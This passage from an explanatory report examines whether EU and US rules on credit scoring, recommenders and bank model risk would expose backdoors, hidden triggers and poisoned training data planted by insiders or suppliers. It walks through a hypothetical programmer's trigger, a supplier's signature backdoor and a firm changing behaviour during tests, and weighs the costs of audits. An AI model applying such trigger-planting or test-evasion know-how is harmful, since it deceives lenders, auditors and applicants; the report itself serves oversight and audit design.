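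An auditor often depends on the lender for data. Upstart supplied the records and the estimates of applicants' race and sex that Relman Colfax used, and the platform that Coots and colleagues studied did not share its risk scores. A firm that recognises a test can also change its model's behaviour during the test. An auditor can reduce this risk by working from decisions the lender made before it knew about the audit, and by checking a sample of them against the letters applicants received.

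## What the law requires lenders and platforms to check

A lender that trusts its model has little reason to pay for audits voluntarily. EU and US rules require lenders and platforms to check their models, but mostly for inaccuracy or for unfairness to the people they refuse. These checks will usually expose a hidden preference only if it also makes the model inaccurate or unfair to those people. Several of the rules changed in 2026, and some of the changes reduced what firms have to check.

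### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not shops' product recommenders. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the model, which may be the bank itself or a supplier like Snoogle.

As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported, but the EU then amended the act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for credit scoring as 2 December 2027. The delay was partly meant to let companies have technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital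 Omnibus for AI approved*. The act also largely exempts models already in use when the duties begin, until somebody significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore run an older model for years without meeting the duties.

Once the duties apply, training data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This gives providers a reason to check their labels against payment records. The check would expose false labels but not every trigger.

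The system must also log its operation automatically. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, although banks follow financial record-keeping rules, which may require longer. Six months would be far too short if auditors waited two years to see which borrowers defaulted. Providers must state their models' accuracy, but a backdoor barely changes that figure.

Only the article on cybersecurity mentions the threat directly, requiring measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and "model poisoning" (tampering with ready-made components used in training). It doesn't prescribe a test, and the detectors in the loan experiments often failed. The article also concentrates on attacks by "unauthorised third parties". Snoogle is not a third party to its own model, and an employee with permission to edit the parameters may not count as unauthorised.

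For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside inspector, so Snoogle would certify the model in which it had hidden the backdoor. The duties are more useful against tampering that the provider doesn't know about, such as poisoned records from a broker. Snoogle would also have to write false documentation to appear compliant, which could later help a prosecutor.

### Explaining and auditing recommenders

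The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online shops and other platforms, except small ones, to state in their terms and conditions which main parameters determine what they recommend and why some count more than others. A shop that multiplied its own goods' scores by 1.5 would probably have to disclose this as a main parameter, even if the EU's separate ban on self-preferencing didn't cover the shop. A secret word that promotes a handful of products is unlikely to count as a main parameter.

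Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with the act, including whether it has explained its recommender properly. The platform must give the auditor the relevant data and access to its premises. An auditor who compared the published explanation with the ranking formula could find a constant skew that the platform had left out of the explanation.

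A trigger would be much harder to find. If one engineer had planted it, the platform's managers wouldn't know about it, so their honest answers wouldn't help the auditor. The platform also chooses its auditor, much as Practice Fusion paid for the organisation that reviewed its alerts. The act limits this conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the result, auditors who recently sold the platform related services, and auditors who have served it for more than ten years.

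No general federal law in the United States requires similar explanations or audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a shop that deceives its customers, but it first needs a reason to suspect the shop.

### What US law gives refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

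These letters could help expose a trigger that made a model reject a rival company's employees. If the stated reason was missed payments and the applicant had never missed one, the applicant would have good grounds to complain. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to assess them, for 25 months after the decision. That is long enough for many tests based on loan defaults, but the lender may not have kept the version of the model that made the decision.

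Lenders can also disadvantage a group without intending to. Under disparate-impact liability, a policy that has this effect is unlawful if it has no legitimate business justification. This gave lenders a reason to compare approval rates between groups even when they did not suspect bias.

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removes this "effects test" from Regulation B. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date was 21 July, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In August the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

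Opponents have challenged the CFPB's rule in two federal courts. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs in the first case, filed in May, argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority. They include BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test for discrimination. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the rule would affect firms that do this work, so the two companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Civil-rights and community-development groups filed the second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

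ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, so a constant skew planted against minority applicants would be illegal. An investigator would probably first notice the skew in the group's approval rate, but lenders now have less reason to calculate that rate. Disparate-impact claims are still possible under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule. Mortgage lenders have sued to stop the New Jersey rule (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

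### Massachusetts and a student lender's model

States can also act against individual lenders. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk of its models harming non-white and non-citizen applicants.

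Earnest's scoring model used the average default rate associated with an applicant's college as one input. Two people with the same income and payment record could receive different scores because they had attended different colleges. The state alleged that this variable led to unequal approval rates and loan terms, according to Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives*. Earnest also used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early in a three-stage process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). A test that examined only the final score would miss any bias in those rules, because the rejected applicants would never reach that stage.

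Earnest must now maintain a detailed governance structure for its models and report regularly on its compliance, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Nobody alleged secret tampering with the models, and the group comparisons that such a settlement encourages would be unlikely to reveal a rare trigger.

### Bank supervisors and model risk

Bank supervisors have a different reason to care about models, since a bad one can lose a bank a lot of money. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it, then monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent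 of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed.

A bank that did all of this well would have a reasonable chance of noticing a corrupt broker's defaults. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor control of its models leads to legal violations or "unsafe or unsound practices".

Most banks can also expect less pressure to follow the new guidance. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The 2011 guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no fixed frequency. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

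The new guidance does not mention tampering or poisoned data. Its definition of a model also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that read the definition narrowly might validate the credit model but never check the software that prepares applications for it. An insider could plant a backdoor in that software too.

The guidance accepts that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still recommends that the bank understand a purchased model's design and development data, and monitor its results. A bank could try to do all this with Snoogle's model and still miss the signature backdoor. Separate guidance from 2023 suggests that banks negotiate the right to audit their suppliers, but a small bank may have little power to insist. In September 2026 the OCC proposed tailoring its supplier guidance for community banks, as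 part of an effort to reduce their burden.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. (Following an executive order, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence".) The framework recommends that monitoring cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A rarely used trigger fits the second category. But the framework isn't binding and mainly concerns generative AI and AI agents, so an ordinary tree-based credit model stays under the April guidance.

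Federal law generally requires an on-site examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months. Examiners have begun to ask about AI during these visits (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of suggested questions and documents in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). But the OCC is limiting how many days its examiners may spend at a bank (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). An examiner with little time will probably read the bank's own validation report rather than test the model.

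### A loan with no complainant

Suppose a programmer at a bank plants a trigger in its credit-scoring model and tells a friend with no steady income which answers to give to activate it. The model approves a loan of 12,000 dollars. The bank doesn't have to send a refusal letter, and the friend has no reason to complain. Other applicants get the same decisions as before, so they have nothing to report either. The bank is the victim, but its records show a loan that its model rated as safe.

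Discrimination law is poorly suited to backdoors that favour chosen applicants. It protects applicants from unfair treatment based on characteristics such as race or sex, and it relies on rejected applicants to complain or on investigators to find differences between groups. Even 200 applicants favoured by a backdoor would barely change a large lender's approval rates.

Other laws do forbid what the programmer did. If the friend paid for the secret, both could face charges under the federal bank bribery law, which carries a maximum sentence of 30 years for a bribe worth more than 1,000 dollars. If no money changed hands, prosecutors could still charge a scheme to defraud the bank, which carries the same maximum. Lying on a loan application is a separate crime, but a trigger can consist entirely of true answers. The friend may really want 12,000 dollars over 36 months and have lived at the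 same address for four years, and another applicant could innocently give the same answers by chance.

These laws punish the crime but don't require anyone to look for it. US banks must report a crime by an insider, whatever the amount, but only once they suspect it. Federal limits on lending to insiders cover directors, senior executives and major shareholders, so they don't restrict loans to a programmer's friends.

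US safety-and-soundness rules require banks to maintain internal controls, an internal audit system and sound lending procedures, and examiners can check these before anyone suspects a crime. If an examiner found that staff could edit a live model's parameters without approval, as staff at Two Sigma could, the supervisor could demand a correction without proving that anybody had abused the access. But supervisors mostly worry about losses large enough to endanger a bank, which a few bad personal loans won't cause.

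The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. A bank could meet part of this duty by comparing the digital fingerprint of the model it approved with that of the model it is running. The act also requires contracts for critical services to give the bank and its supervisor broad rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If the bank's contract with Snoogle covered a critical service, the bank could use those rights to look for a signature check in the code.

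### How much should auditors see?

Legal access to a model varies a great deal:

| Who looks | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| A refused US applicant | The main reasons for the refusal | After a refusal |
| The yearly auditor of a very large EU platform | Relevant data and premises | At least once a year |
| An EU authority enforcing the AI Act's high-risk rules | Documents and training data, and source code if those prove insufficient | From December 2027, when it investigates |
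| A US bank examiner | The bank's records and, in some cases, its supplier's | Usually every 12 to 18 months |
| A US state attorney general | Records the office can legally demand | Usually after a complaint or a suspicion |

Wider access would make several of the earlier tests possible. An auditor needs the training data to check its labels, the code to look for a signature check, and the decision logs to group defaults by broker or rerun the approved model. With wider access, Coots and colleagues would not have had to build a substitute for the risk scores that the lending platform withheld.

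Logs and original applications are often more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an auditor could read every weight, find nothing, and still be unable to rule out a backdoor.

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, letting rivals copy a model and applicants learn how to game it. This is a good argument against publishing the model, but a weaker one against letting a few auditors inspect it on the company's own computers. The Digital Services Act already lets platforms remove confidential material from the audit reports they publish, as long as regulators receive the full version.

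The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 case involving the credit-information firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a firm can't avoid explaining such a decision merely by claiming a trade secret. The firm must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the customer's rights against the firm's. The ruling concerns an individual's right to an explanation, but the same procedure could settle disputes over auditors' access.

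Privacy is harder to protect. Loan files contain people's incomes, debts and addresses, and an auditor who wants to know whether 200 borrowers share phone numbers or bank accounts needs the details that anonymisation removes. The lender could preserve the matches by replacing each number with the same code wherever it appears. Tests for discrimination also need information about race, which US lenders generally can't ask for outside home lending. In the EU, the amended AI Act widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help auditors find bias against a group, but it doesn't obviously cover a search for a favoured party.

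Cost is the best argument against inspecting everything every year. Suppose a hidden trigger gets 200 loans of 12,000 dollars each approved, and these cause 50 extra defaults. If the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, it loses 360,000 dollars in total. A full inspection of the weights, data and logs that costs 200,000 dollars would then pay for itself only if its chance of preventing such a loss is at least 56%. Few lenders could justify an estimate that high without a specific reason to suspect a backdoor.

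Rerunning the approved model and comparing labels with the ledger would cost much less, so a lender could do both regularly and order a full inspection only if the results looked odd. It would have to save the logs and old model versions from the start, because they may be impossible to recreate once someone is suspicious.
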